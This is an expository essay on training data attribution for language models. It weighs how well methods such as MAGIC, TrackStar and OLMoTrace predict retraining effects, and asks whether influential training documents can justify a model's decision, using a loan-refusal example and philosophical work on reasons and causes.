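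When Ilyas and Engstrom removed random subsets containing 1 per cent of an image classifier's training data, MAGIC achieved an LDS of 0.96, against 0.25 for earlier methods. For Gemma-2B, a two-billion-parameter language model that they fine-tuned to follow instructions, MAGIC achieved 0.97, while the earlier methods did no better than guessing. The comparison slightly disadvantages those methods, because some of them aim to predict the average result of retraining rather than the result of one fixed run. Chen and colleagues, one of whom is Ilyas, also obtained high scores with MAGIC. For an image classifier, it achieved 0.91 after they removed 1 per cent of the data and 0.78 after they removed 5 per cent. For their small language model, both figures were above 0.99.

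MAGIC has serious limits. Its accuracy falls as more training data is removed, and Ilyas and Engstrom tested removals of up to 20 per cent. It also needs training to respond smoothly to small changes in how examples are weighted, and many standard training routines do not. One workaround is to train normally for a few hundred steps and treat the resulting model as the starting point, but then MAGIC cannot attribute anything to the data used in those steps.

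Each query also needs its own backward pass, which takes three to five times as much compute as training the model. One query on the image classifier took 15 minutes on a single processor. This was faster than the older methods, but a lender with ten thousand refused applicants would need ten thousand passes. Chen and colleagues tried to share passes between queries. With 50 passes for 500 queries, their best method reached an average LDS of 0.34 on images and 0.39 on text. With 100 passes, it reached 0.45 and 0.55. A companion method reproduced the exact scores with much less total error but had a lower LDS, because total error depends mainly on the queries with large scores, while the LDS counts every query equally. Each applicant is one query, so the LDS seems the fairer measure here.

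Other trajectory methods approximate the training run instead of differentiating through all of it, and Deng and colleagues measured the sources of error in these methods. The biggest correctable error came from assuming the wrong optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into parameter changes. Existing formulas assume plain gradient steps, but developers almost always use AdamW, which adjusts each parameter's step using a running record of past gradients. The table gives the rank correlation between the estimated and actual effects of leaving one example out of one update. Each range covers three learning rates, which control step size.

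| Model | Assuming plain gradient steps | Accounting for AdamW |
|---|---|---|
| Perceptron, handwritten digits | 0.08 to 0.72 | 0.21 to 0.79 |
| Convolutional network, handwritten digits | 0.02 to 0.53 | 0.09 to 0.79 |
| GPT-2, Wikipedia text | 0.37 to 0.48 | 0.73 to 0.84 |
| Llama 3.2 (1 billion parameters), instructions | 0.16 to 0.33 | 0.28 to 0.67 |

In every row, the smallest learning rate gave the best result. The estimates were also more accurate for examples used near the end of the run, because each training step after an example is used adds error to its estimate. Documents from early in a large language model's training are therefore the hardest to score, and they may include most of the text from which the model learned about borrowers and debt in general.

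### Removing the examples that score highest

The LDS uses random removals, but someone who wants to act on the scores will remove the highest-ranked examples. Luo and colleagues tried this with four language models of one to seven billion parameters. They studied abstention, where a model declines to answer a question that has no reliable answer. They used EK-FAC to score the examples in each model's fine-tuning data and selected the top and bottom 2.5 per cent. They then either deleted the selected examples or doubled their weight, and retrained from the same starting model with the data in the same order.

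If the scores were right, deleting the examples scored as harmful or doubling those scored as helpful should have made the models abstain more often. The effects were unstable, differed between models and sometimes went the wrong way, and other weights gave no consistent pattern either. However, rewriting the responses in the same examples shifted the behaviour strongly in the intended direction, and more than rewriting random examples did. So the ranking was useful for choosing which examples to rewrite, but not for predicting the effect of deleting or reweighting them. That is enough for a developer who wants to change a model, but an applicant who asks whether the refusal depended on certain documents needs an accurate prediction of what would happen without them.

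A test on much smaller models had the opposite result. In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied how models with 67 million parameters learn 15 points of English grammar. For each point, they set aside the sentences that directly show the construction, removed the 60,000 most influential of the rest, and trained a model from scratch. Accuracy fell more than when they removed random sentences of similar length and word frequency, for all 15 points and all five models they started from. The extra drop ranged from 3.2 to 44.4 percentage points, with a median of about 12.

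Dai and colleagues also removed about 2.5 per cent of the data, so the size of the removal does not explain the difference. The stage of training may explain it, since the small models learned everything they knew from the edited corpus, while the larger ones had learned a great deal before fine-tuning. The difference may also come from how the studies measured success. Dai and colleagues tested nearly the same preference between sentences that they had used to compute the scores, whereas Luo and colleagues scored examples by their effect on the probability of certain replies and then counted how often the models abstained. Neither study shows which explanation is right. Dai and colleagues' result is also weaker evidence than a high LDS would be, because it shows that the top group matters more than a random one but not that the scores predicted how much.

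### When methods disagree

If retraining a model to check a method's scores is too expensive, a developer may instead judge the method by how useful it is for other tasks. *DATE-LM* (2025), a benchmark for attribution in language models, tests methods on selecting training data, filtering out toxic or biased examples, and tracing facts to their sources. No method was best at all three, and simple techniques that do not attempt attribution were sometimes good enough.

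Kachler and colleagues ran one of the filtering tasks on a model with a billion parameters. Each method had to find 66 toxic examples in a pool of 10,000, and a perfect ranking would score 1. LESS, which compares gradients, scored 0.659. DataInf, which also uses gradients and adds an estimate of curvature, scored only 0.152. BM25, a search formula that matches words without using the model, scored 0.292. Because the task was to find toxic text, these scores do not show which method best predicts the result of retraining, which is the accuracy that matters to the applicant.

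Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, compared 12 methods. They fine-tuned seven language models on each of five datasets, then used every method to rank the same 1,000 documents for each of the 35 resulting models. The methods belong to four families, which use gradients, the model's internal states, text embeddings from a separate model, or shared words. Rankings from different families had little in common, and the correlation between gradient and embedding methods was negligible.

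An easier test was whether one method's scores could predict which of two documents another method would rank higher. Guessing would be right half the time. Only pairs of methods from the same family were consistently right more than 75 per cent of the time. Across families, the only pairs above 65 per cent combined a word-based method with an embedding method.

Some disagreement with word-matching methods is to be expected, because they aren't meant to predict the effects of retraining. Disagreement among gradient methods, which are meant to predict those effects, would be more worrying, and the evidence on it is mixed. Schoenegger and Roth found that influence functions and plain gradient comparison agreed well on pairs of documents but had almost no correlation over the full ranking. They warn that someone acting in bad faith could pick whichever method supports the claim they want to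 make. An honest lender has a similar problem, because it must choose a method before showing the applicant anything, and that choice will largely determine which documents appear.

### What it takes to run the scores or check them

The gradient of a single training example has one number for each model parameter. For a model with 110 billion parameters, it would fill 220 gigabytes at two bytes per number. In *dattri-LLM*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran several attribution methods on models of that size with four high-end processors. To avoid storing whole gradients, they used random projections that can shrink each layer's gradient to 4,096 numbers. But each run scored only 512 training sequences, while a Llama 3-class model learned from roughly 100 billion examples.

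In Kachler and colleagues' timings, LESS needed about 80 minutes to score 10,000 examples for their billion-parameter model. At that rate, 100 billion examples would take roughly 1,500 years on the same hardware, though a developer could divide the work among many machines. Storage grows as well. The gradient index for TrackStar, another attribution method, takes up 87 terabytes. Researchers therefore often score only part of the data. Sindlinger and colleagues, for example, sampled five million sentences from their corpus. Documents outside the sample cannot appear in the results, however influential they were.

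Kachler and colleagues' remedy is a small model trained to imitate gradient rankings. It did the same filtering task in about two minutes, plus four minutes of preparation, and scored nearly the same as LESS. It can hardly predict the effects of retraining better than the rankings it imitates, and it performs much worse on kinds of text it was not trained on.

Using smaller versions of the model can also save money. *Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025) found that changes in the training data generally affected the predictions of large and small models in very similar ways, even when the small model was 175 times smaller. This was true even of some small models that were no more accurate than random guessing. Models 370 times smaller tended to predict the large model's behaviour poorly. The changes were to the overall mix of training data, so the result is much more useful for estimating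 the effect of leaving out a kind of source than the effect of leaving out a single document.

To run a gradient method, an outsider needs the model's parameters, the ability to compute gradients from them, the training data and substantial computing power. Trajectory methods also need saved checkpoints and a record of the data order, and sometimes the optimizer state. An applicant who can only send questions to a model and read its replies has none of this.

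An outsider who has the corpus but not the model can still search it for similar passages, or train small models with and without a whole category of documents. An outsider who has neither can ask the developer what the method's LDS is on a smaller model, how much the list of documents changes with another seed, whether a method from a different family finds the same documents, and what happened when the developer deleted the top-scoring group and repeated the fine-tuning. The developer can answer these questions without releasing the corpus, but the outsider then has to trust the answers. Openly released models and datasets let outsiders check the scores directly, and most of the tests described here relied on them.

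### Which models and removals the tests cover

The table lists the main retraining tests on language models, with the largest model in each.

| Test | Largest language model | Stage of training | What the researchers removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilyas and Engstrom | 2 billion parameters | Fine-tuning | Random sets, from 1 per cent upwards |
| Chen and colleagues | 92 million | Fine-tuning | Random sets of 1 or 5 per cent |
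| Deng and colleagues | 1 billion | Fine-tuning | One example from one update |
| Luo and colleagues | 7 billion | Fine-tuning | The top or bottom 2.5 per cent |
| Dai and colleagues | 67 million | All of it | An influential 2.5 per cent |

None of these tests involved removing a single document from the pretraining of a model with billions of parameters, which is the case that matters most if a general-purpose language model refused the loan. The scores may well be less accurate there, because the training run is much longer, which gives approximation errors more steps to build up, and because one document among billions has a smaller effect, which noise can hide more easily.

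A lender is better placed if it fine-tunes a modest model on a few thousand of its own past files. With a suitably smooth training routine and a complete record of the run, it could predict quite accurately how leaving out a small batch of those files would have changed one applicant's result. This would take a few times as much compute as the fine-tuning. The lender could then check the prediction by leaving the files out and fine-tuning again.

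## What makes something a reason and not only a cause

A lender whose attribution scores passed every retraining test would know which past files its refusal depended on, but it would still have to work out whether any of them was a reason to refuse. Philosophers have long argued about how reasons differ from causes, mostly with human decisions in mind, and some of their arguments apply to models better than others.

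### Three things people mean by a reason

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* uses the example of a government that taxes sugary drinks. The tax will help reduce child obesity, which counts in its favour whether or not anyone in the government cares about obesity. A consideration that counts in favour of an action is a **normative reason**. But the ministers may have introduced the tax because they own shares in a company that sells low-sugar drinks. The effect on their shares is then their **motivating reason**, the consideration they acted on, and it does nothing to show that the tax is a good policy.

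An **explanatory reason** is any fact that explains why something happened. Suppose a tax passed in a close vote while a rail strike kept several opponents at home. The strike helps explain why the tax passed, but nobody voted for the tax because of the strike, and the strike isn't an argument for it.

The same fact can play more than one of these roles. If ministers tax sugary drinks to reduce obesity, the reason they act on is also a reason in favour of the tax. Jonathan Dancy, whom the encyclopedia quotes, therefore treats "normative" and "motivating" as labels for two questions about reasons, not for two sorts of thing. A normative reason can also be outweighed by a stronger reason on the other side. If the tax fell heavily on poor households, the effect on obesity would still count in its favour, but perhaps not enough to justify it.

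In the lender's table of five records, the three defaults help explain the refusal. They were also motivating reasons, because the lender looked at them and acted on them. They were good reasons if they were correct, relevant and numerous enough. A repayment that a clerk had mistyped as a default would motivate the lender just as much as a real default.

Philosophers disagree about whether a reasonable mistake can give someone a normative reason. In a well-known example, Sam orders a gin and tonic and gets a glass of petrol that looks just like one. Perspectivists hold that Sam has a reason to drink it, given what he reasonably believes, and objectivists hold that he has none. The dispute affects how much to blame a lender that could not have known about the typing error. It matters less to the applicant, since on either view the lender cannot keep relying on the record once it learns of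 the error.

### Where a belief came from and whether it is right

In *Experience and Prediction*, the philosopher of science Hans Reichenbach (1938) distinguished how people reach a result from how they justify it. He observed that real thinking is vague and skips steps, and that the theory of knowledge replaces it with a "rational reconstruction", a series of justifiable steps from the starting point to the conclusion. He compared this to how a mathematician finds a theorem in one way and presents the proof to the public in another. He named the two settings the context of discovery and the context of justification. The terms date from this book, although Richardson notes in *Freedom in a Scientific Society* that the idea is much older.

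The chemist August Kekulé said that the ring structure of benzene came to him in a daydream about a snake seizing its own tail. The daydream was part of how he discovered the structure, but the chemical evidence is what justifies accepting it. Anyone who rejected the structure because of the daydream would commit the **genetic fallacy**, judging a claim by its origin when the origin has no bearing on whether the claim is true. Accepting a claim because of its respectable origin can be the same mistake.

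A list of influential documents can lead readers to wrongly dismiss or accept an output because of where it came from. A loan refusal looks baseless if it traces back to bad-tempered forum posts and sound if it traces back to a banking textbook. But the people on the forum may have been right about that kind of loan, and the textbook may be forty years out of date.

Origins do matter when a claim depends on them for its support. If someone believes that a bridge is closed only because a friend said so, learning that the friend made it up removes the grounds for the belief, though the bridge may still be closed. (Philosophers call a fact that takes away a justification in this way a defeater.)

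Reichenbach's distinction is also less sharp than its later reputation suggests. *Criticizing a Difference of Contexts* points out that he did not call it normative and that he introduced it to explain what he regarded as a descriptive task. A rational reconstruction had to correspond to the thinking it replaced, and he believed that people who saw one would recognise what they had really meant. This is hard to apply to a language model, because if a lender writes a tidy argument for a refusal afterwards and asks the model whether that was its reasoning, the reply is only another output.

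Sellars similarly argued in *Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind* that to call a state "knowing" is to place it in "the logical space of reasons", where people justify what they say, rather than to describe it empirically. A thermometer can show that it is three degrees outside and a person can say so, but only the person can answer "How do you know?" and has to withdraw the claim if there is no good answer. An attribution score is an empirical description in this sense, because it measures how one quantity varies with another. A training document enters the space of reasons when somebody offers it as grounds for the refusal and is prepared to defend it.

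### The argument in four steps

These distinctions suggest an argument against using attribution scores as justification:

1. An attribution score measures how an output depends on a training example.
2. The fact that an output depends on something does not show that the thing supports it.
3. A justification must cite what supports the decision.
4. An attribution score alone therefore justifies nothing.

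The opening claim about what scores measure is close to a definition, but it overstates how well they measure it. Scores for large models are only estimates, and different methods estimate different kinds of dependence. They also cover only part of what produced the output. Kasirzadeh (2021), in *Reasons, Values, Stakeholders*, discusses a job candidate, Nora, whom a company turns down on an algorithm's recommendation. She divides the explanation into five stages: the training data, the learning process, the learned function, the features that represent Nora, and the prediction for those features. A score for one past employee's file treats the learning method and the features as fixed, although a different choice of either might have got Nora the job. These limits don't weaken the argument, because the scores still measure only dependence.

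The mistyped record shows why dependence is not enough to make something a reason. Removing it lowers the lender's estimate by the same amount as removing a real default, because the calculation uses the table's entries whether or not they are true. Even a perfect attribution method would give the false record and the true ones the same score.

The scores in this table do follow the evidence, since each default pushes the estimate up, as evidence of risk should. But they do so only because averaging is a sensible way to learn from records that are correct and relevant. The scores don't show whether the records are correct and relevant, so somebody has to establish that by other means.

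Hardly any piece of evidence justifies a claim alone, so needing further support doesn't by itself set attribution apart. A thermometer reading, for example, supports a claim about a room's temperature only if the thermometer works. But a working thermometer gives information about the room, which is what we wanted to know about. Even a working attribution method gives information about the model, so the lender needs a further argument to draw a conclusion about the applicant.

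### If reasons are causes

The argument treats causing and supporting as separate relations. When Donald Davidson published "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" in 1963, many philosophers went further and believed that a person's reasons could not be causes at all. According to *Reasons, actions, and the will*, Davidson was mainly responsible for overturning that consensus.

The opening paper of Davidson (2001), *Essays on Actions and Events*, relies on the observation that someone can have a reason for an action, and perform it, without performing it for that reason. Suppose a loan officer knows that an applicant has missed several payments but refuses the loan because he dislikes the applicant's accent. The missed payments are a reason to refuse, but they are not why he refuses. According to Davidson, the reason for which someone acts is the one that causes the action, and here the missed payments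 do not cause the refusal.

Davidson claims that reasons are causes, but not that all causes are reasons, so an attribution method that finds the causes of a decision does not necessarily find reasons for it. A cause counts as a reason, in his account, only if it combines a favourable attitude towards some kind of action with a belief that the action is of that kind. In his example, he flips a switch to light a room and, without knowing it, alerts a prowler. His desire for light led to both results, but it was his reason only for turning on the light.

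In a later essay in the same book, on weakness of will, Davidson also argues that the reason with the most causal force need not be the one the person considers best. Someone who has another drink against their better judgment acts on a reason that is causally stronger but that they consider worse. Ranking documents by influence ranks them by causal strength, so the documents at the top need not contain the best reasons for the output.

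Philosophers of knowledge use causation in a similar way. They call the relation between a belief and the reason for which someone holds it the **basing relation**. On causal accounts, a belief is based on a reason only if the reason helps to produce or sustain the belief. Suppose the loan officer's dislike of the accent also convinced him that the applicant was a bad risk. The file contained good evidence for that conclusion, but he did not base his belief on it, so his belief was not justified.

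A lender might defend a refusal by saying that its model learned from ten thousand repayment histories. If removing all of them would leave the output unchanged, and nothing else in the data made up for their absence, the output was not based on those histories, however good they were as evidence. An accurate attribution method could show this. If the histories did influence the output, the method still could not show that they were good evidence.

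Influence and support together may not be enough for basing. Davidson describes a climber who wants to be rid of the weight and danger of holding another man on a rope, and who knows he could do this by loosening his grip. The thought unnerves him so much that he loosens his grip without choosing to. His desire and belief gave him a reason to loosen his grip and caused him to loosen it, but he did not act for that reason. Philosophers call this a deviant causal chain. Davidson wrote that he despaired of spelling out the right way for attitudes to cause an action.

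Training could produce deviant chains too. Suppose the training data include a lending manual that correctly states that applicants with four recent missed payments usually default. The model rates an applicant who has missed four as high risk, but no longer does so if the developer removes the manual and retrains it. The manual is true, relevant and influential, so it looks like the model's basis for the rating. But the manual's worked examples may all end with the words "high risk", and the model may have learned from them to finish any form with that layout the same way. It would then have given the same rating to an applicant with a spotless record.

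An attribution score measures the size of the manual's effect but not how that effect came about, so the score could be the same in either case. The lender would learn more by changing the four missed payments in the application to none and checking whether the rating changes.

### Justification by a reliable process

Alvin Goldman's **reliabilism**, set out in 1979, challenges the claim that a justification must cite what supports the decision. It holds, roughly, that a belief is justified if the process that produced it tends to produce true beliefs. Most people can recognise a friend across a busy street without being able to say which features they recognised. Their belief is still justified, because they recognise familiar faces reliably. On this view, the causal history of a belief is part of what justifies it, and attribution studies the causal history of outputs.

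But reliability is a success rate, which a list of influential documents does not contain. To estimate it, the lender has to compare the model's earlier ratings with what happened, and can do so without knowing which documents influenced the model. If the model rated 200 past borrowers as high risk and 150 of them defaulted, those ratings were right three times out of four.

Attribution could be more useful for deciding which process produced a belief, a problem that reliabilists have never fully solved. The same rating is a product of "asking the model", "asking the model about self-employed people" and "asking the model about someone with this name", and each of these processes may have a different success rate. If attribution showed that one applicant's rating depended almost entirely on a news story about a fraudster with the same name, the model's overall record would be a poor defence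 of that rating.

The argument's third step is therefore too narrow. A lender can defend a rating with evidence that the process behind it is reliable, as well as with evidence about the applicant. An attribution score is neither kind of evidence, so the conclusion still holds. Reliabilism is also a theory of when a belief is justified, whereas a lender has to justify a refusal to the applicant. A loan officer with an unexplained ability to predict defaults might be justified in believing that someone will default, but saying "I'm usually right" gives the applicant little reason for the refusal.

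### Whether a model has reasons of its own

Basing and motivating reasons both assume someone who can treat one thing as a ground for another, and it isn't obvious that a model can. Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, imagine Lucie, whose bank refuses her a mortgage because an AI system gave her a credit score of 550. The bank can show her every step of the calculation, but she wants to know how the score resulted from meaningful considerations the system took into account, such as her late card payments. The bank replies that the numbers inside the network mean nothing individually. If that is right, it is hard to see what the system's motivating reasons could be.

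Cappelen and Dever think that philosophy can do better than the bank's answer. They propose explaining what an AI system's states mean by looking outside the system, including at its causal history. Lucie's bank tells her that the same program, trained on different data, could have ended up assessing people's political views. On this account, the training examples help make 550 a credit score at all, but they do not make it the right score for Lucie.

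Zerilli, in *Explaining machine learning decisions*, asks for less. He relies on Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", the strategy of treating something as a rational agent with beliefs and desires when this predicts its behaviour well. People take this stance towards chess computers when they expect them to look for winning moves. He argues that an explanation with roughly this structure is often enough for people to assess whether a decision is justified, if it tracks how the system behaves. A lender might say that its model refused the applicant because it "believes" that people with two recent defaults seldom repay. Anyone with access to the model could test that explanation by changing the number of defaults.

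But that explanation doesn't mention any training document. The same is true of people. A loan officer may have learned to worry about recent defaults from a textbook twenty years ago, but the officer's reason for refusing a loan is the applicant's defaults, not the textbook. So even if models do have motivating reasons, these will usually be facts about the applicant, and the training examples will explain how the model came to respond to those facts. In the table of five, past borrowers' records could be motivating reasons only because the lender read them, and they were the lender's reasons.

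### Doing without the explanation

Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) argue in *Justifiability and AI* that a decision can be justified without reference to its causes. They hold that people can trust a reliable model that nobody can explain, provided there is an acceptable ethical justification for how its use distributes benefits and harms. Similarly, doctors have recommended paracetamol for decades although researchers still do not fully understand how it relieves pain.

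Babic and colleagues' main comparison is with American appeal courts. An appellate judge examines whether the trial judge's stated reasons are sound, not what really moved the trial judge. They apply the same approach to Tom, whom an algorithm has placed 57th in a queue of 100 for a kidney. They argue that he is owed a justification, not an explanation. The justification would address matters such as his need, his chances of surviving the operation, and whether his race played any part. If all 50 white patients, who are older and in poor health, are ahead of all 50 black patients, who are young and otherwise healthy, it is hard to see what could justify his place. People can see this problem without looking inside the algorithm. They would have to supply the moral reasoning themselves, which Babic and colleagues doubt that software can do.

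A lender would defend refusing a loan by citing the applicant's debts, the default rate among similar borrowers and the fairness of its threshold. Attribution scores would not help with that defense.

Two of Babic and colleagues' own examples count against leaving causes out entirely. In a footnote, they concede that evidence of a bribe would be relevant to an appeal. Yet a bribe is a fact about why the judge reached the decision, and the stated reasons may still be good. They also describe an organ-allocation algorithm that follows fair criteria, except that it slightly penalises anyone who drives a red sports car. They rightly use it to show that understanding an algorithm can reduce trust in it. But someone who looked only at the fair criteria would have gone on trusting it, and the penalty might be too small to notice in the outcomes. A justification may need to contain only normative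 reasons, but checking that nothing has corrupted the decision can require knowing its causes.

Tajouri, Meinard and colleagues (2026), in *Explainability and justification of automatic-decision making*, also separate explanation from justification, but give more weight to the person who receives the decision. In their account, a justification gives reasons meant to make the decision acceptable to that person. They draw on the philosopher Jürgen Habermas to distinguish four kinds of justification, which appeal to technical standards, shared norms, the recipient's own values, or open argument between the parties. They also adopt the legal theorist Chaïm Perelman's idea that an argument succeeds when it wins the reasoned agreement of its audience.

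In their version of the loan case, "your income is below the threshold" is an explanation, but the applicant can reasonably ask who chose the threshold. A justification would add that the lender set it, using statistics and regulatory guidelines, to keep people from taking on debts they cannot repay, and that the lender will reassess anyone close to the threshold.

Their case study is admission to French universities, where a single department can receive between 500 and 1,000 appeals a year and universities may send standard replies. The designers of the national platform, Parcoursup, defend it as lawful. Most rejected students believe that a good student deserves a place on the course of their choice. That complaint is not about legality, and a correct account of the matching algorithm does not answer it.

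The weakness of this approach is that people can accept bad reasons and reject good ones. Tajouri and colleagues acknowledge part of the problem. They describe an employer that rejects everyone from outside an affluent neighbourhood and says it wants to support the local economy, when its real aim is to exclude poorer or minority candidates. Many people might accept the stated reason. Tajouri and colleagues could answer that only reasons that survive open and well-informed deliberation count. In that case, the quality of the reasons justifies the decision, and agreement is at best a sign of that quality. The people deliberating would also need causal evidence of what drove the employer's decisions.

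Loi, Ferrario and Viganò (2020), in *Transparency as design publicity*, justify individual decisions by justifying the system that makes them. The operator publishes the system's goals, how it turned them into measurable quantities, how well the system performs, and proof that it applies the same rules to everyone. For example, the vendor of a face recognition system that keeps terrorists out of a stadium might have to disclose that the system treats letting in a terrorist as no worse than turning away an innocent fan. Security experts could then object. On this account, training data matter as a whole, for example if they include too few faces from some ethnic group, and the influence of a single example has no special role.

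Loi and colleagues borrow John Rawls's idea that the results of just institutions are just if people run those institutions consistently and impartially. If a lender's system pursues justifiable goals well enough and treats everyone by the same rules, even its refusals of people who would have repaid are justified.

An applicant might accept all of this and still ask, "Why can't you make an exception for me?" Loi and colleagues reply with the example of a hospital that allocates scarce treatment by lottery but gives it directly to the head physician's son. This exception is incompatible with respecting the other patients equally. If everyone who wanted an exception got one, the system would no longer achieve the goals that justified it.

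That is a good answer to someone asking for a favour, but an applicant refused because of a mistyped record is asking the lender to apply its rule to the correct facts. The lender can do this consistently by correcting every such error it finds. To find these errors, it needs information about particular decisions that a description of the system's design does not provide.

Consistency is also less reassuring when the rule itself is partly a product of chance. An applicant close to the threshold might be refused a loan in 60 per cent of training runs on the same data and get it in the rest. A lender that trains its model once and applies it to everybody is consistent, yet this applicant may have lost the loan because of a random seed. Unlike the hospital's patients, who knew they were in a lottery, the applicant may not know that chance played a part. Loi and colleagues want operators to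 announce and justify any change in outcomes that comes from retraining, but that would not cover the role of chance in the first run.

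## Examples that influence an output and examples that support it

Suppose the lender's model refuses a loan and adds that borrowers in the applicant's trade often default. The lender could look for the training documents that led the model to make this claim, or for any documents that show the claim is true. Researchers call both searches "attribution". The two searches often find different documents on factual questions, partly because of errors in the attribution methods and partly because models learn facts from text that does not state them.

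### Two tests for a source

Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*, gave the two searches separate names. **Corroborative attribution** identifies sources whose content supports an output. Its tests, called evaluators, compare the source with the output. An exact-match test accepts only a source that contains the output word for word, a paraphrase test accepts a rewording, and an entailment test accepts any source from which the output logically follows. The source need not be in the training data, and the same sources would support the same answer from a different model.

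**Contributive attribution** identifies the training examples that caused an output. Its tests use the leave-one-out comparison, which most methods apply to the loss on the output. Because the loss can change without changing the answer's meaning, Worledge and colleagues also proposed testing whether the meaning changes. Suppose a model says that the Moon's diameter is 3,475 kilometres. If retraining without a certain page made the model say "3,475,000 metres", the page would not count as a contributor under this test, because the answer is the same. If the retrained model said "at least 3,000 kilometres", the page would count, because the new answer no longer implies the old one.

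A source can pass both tests, either one alone, or neither. The table gives an example of each case for a model's correct output that the Munich Symphony Orchestra comes from Germany.

| | Influences the answer | Does not influence it |
|---|---|---|
| **Supports the answer** | A page on the orchestra's history, without which the model would say "Austria" | A similar page that appeared after training ended |
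| **Does not support it** | A notice for a recording by the Amsterdam Baroque Orchestra | A bread recipe |

The recording notice is a real case, which an attribution method ranked first for this answer. The other three are invented.

Experiments usually measure support by entailment, which is a rough substitute because a false page can entail a false answer, and a page can be good evidence for an answer without entailing it. For example, a page that gives someone's birthplace is good evidence of their native language.

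### Measuring both in one model

Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) measured both influence and support for the same facts in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*. They trained a model with eight billion parameters on C4, a collection of English web text with 365 million passages and 160 billion tokens (words and word fragments). They then wrote 5,415 facts as prompts, such as "Carleton College is located in the following country", and searched C4 for passages that influenced or supported the correct answer.

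Their method, TrackStar, compares the gradient of each passage with the gradient of the prompt and answer. It first divides each entry of a gradient by its typical size during training, so that a few large entries do not dominate, and compresses the result to 65,536 numbers. It then gives less weight to what the prompts have in common, because passages that merely resemble the prompt's wording would otherwise rank high. Finally, it scales every gradient to the same size, because long, irrelevant passages tend to have large gradients. Chang and colleagues compared TrackStar with two methods that do not use the model under study: BM25, the word-matching formula, and Gecko, which matches texts by meaning.

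To measure support, they used the rank of the first passage that entails the fact. A passage in first place scores 1, in second place 1/2, and in third place 1/3. The mean reciprocal rank (MRR) is the average of these scores over all facts. For C4, another language model judged which passages entail a fact. In a check by hand, it was wrong about 13 per cent of the passages it had accepted and 11 per cent of those it had rejected.

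Retraining would have taken too much compute, so the researchers measured influence by "tail-patching". They trained the finished model for one more step on a single passage and recorded the change in the probability of the correct answer. They averaged this change over the top ten passages for each fact.

They also ran a separate test on 19.6 million sentences from Wikipedia, in which a dataset already marks the sentences that state each fact.

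| Source of the passages | Wikipedia: MRR | Wikipedia: change in probability | C4: MRR | C4: change in probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.592 | +0.41% | 0.687 | +0.83% |
| Gecko | 0.620 | +0.31% | 0.636 | +0.54% |
| TrackStar | 0.365 | +0.90% | 0.338 | +2.11% |
| Sentences known to state the fact | – | +0.52% | – | – |

The search methods were much better at finding passages that state a fact, but TrackStar's passages influenced the model more than twice as much. TrackStar still found support for many facts. For 51.5 per cent of them, its top ten out of 365 million passages included at least one that entailed the answer.

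The comparison is slightly unfair to the search methods, because TrackStar selects passages for roughly the property that tail-patching measures. Its score refines TracIn's, which estimates how much a training step on one passage changes the loss on a query. The last row of the table is harder to explain this way, because sentences that state the fact outright still moved the model less than the passages TrackStar selected.

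Even so, tail-patching measures how one more training step on a passage changes a finished model, which may differ from the passage's effect during the original training. If the model learned a fact from a sentence early on, another step on that sentence may change little.

Chang and colleagues also tested TRAK, an older gradient method. Its MRR was 0.401 when it searched for the supporting sentences among about 300 distractors per fact, but 0.001 when it searched all 19.6 million sentences. Training on the sentences it retrieved in the full search slightly lowered the probability of the right answer. A lender should therefore ask how large a collection a method was tested on before trusting the documents it returns.

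### What the influential passages contain

Many of TrackStar's passages mention only part of the fact. For facts whose two names appear together in 100 to 1,000 C4 passages, close to 40 per cent of the top passages entailed the answer, and about another 40 per cent at least partly matched one of the names.

Some of these passages probably shaped the model's general expectations. If most questions about language have the answer "English", text that mentions English makes that answer more likely for any such question. Others suggest that the model guessed from names. For the prompt about where Alemayehu Shumye died, which the model correctly completed with "Addis Ababa", the top passage was about a different man called Alemayehu. Others support the answer without entailing it, so the entailment test misses them. The top passage for the native language of Carel Steven Adama van Scheltema gives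 his birthplace as Amsterdam, which is a decent reason to answer "Dutch". A few passages had no visible connection with the question.

The test marked the model's answers to 1,592 of the prompts as wrong, and for 28.5 per cent of those answers TrackStar found a passage that entailed the answer. Many of the answers were correct alternatives. For example, the dataset lists Ricky Gervais as a comedian, the model said "actor", and the top passage calls him a "brilliant British actor". The passage's influence score only brought it to the researchers' attention. The passage helps to justify the model's answer because it describes Gervais as an actor.

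TrackStar ranked supporting passages higher as the models grew from 154 million to eight billion parameters, and as each trained on more text. Chang and colleagues conclude that better models rely more on text that states the facts. If so, influence could become a better guide to support as models improve, though the two still differed widely in the eight-billion-parameter model, the largest they tested.

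### Tools that promise less

Some tools avoid the problem because they are not meant to identify causes. OLMoTrace (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) searches the full training data of an open language model for phrases that appear word for word in its answer. Searching all 4.6 trillion tokens takes about four and a half seconds. The tool keeps the longest matches made of the least common words, then uses BM25 to rank the documents that contain them.

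The tool's makers warn users not to interpret the matching documents as causes of the answer or as evidence for it, but they suggest using the tool for fact-checking. If a model says that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World's Fair, a user can open the matching web page and judge whether to believe it. The tool saves some searching, but the user still has to establish whether the page supports the claim.

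Word-for-word matching has gaps. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports that renaming the variables in code breaks long matches into short, common ones, so the true source no longer ranks first. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) applied OLMoTrace to a model's moral judgements and found that 86 per cent of the matched text was in the model's reasoning and only about 1 per cent in its decisions. A decision may be only a word or two long, which would explain some of the difference. Still, if a refused loan applicant ran OLMoTrace on the lender's model, they might see sources for stock phrases about credit but none for the word "refuse".

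Steerling-8B, a language model from the company Guide Labs, comes with a tool that matches by meaning, converting part of an answer into a list of numbers and retrieving the training passages whose numbers are most similar. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, call this a scalable proxy for influence "rather than a faithful or causal account". The passages may well be worth reading, but a lender that presented them as the basis for refusing a loan would be claiming more than the tool's developers do.

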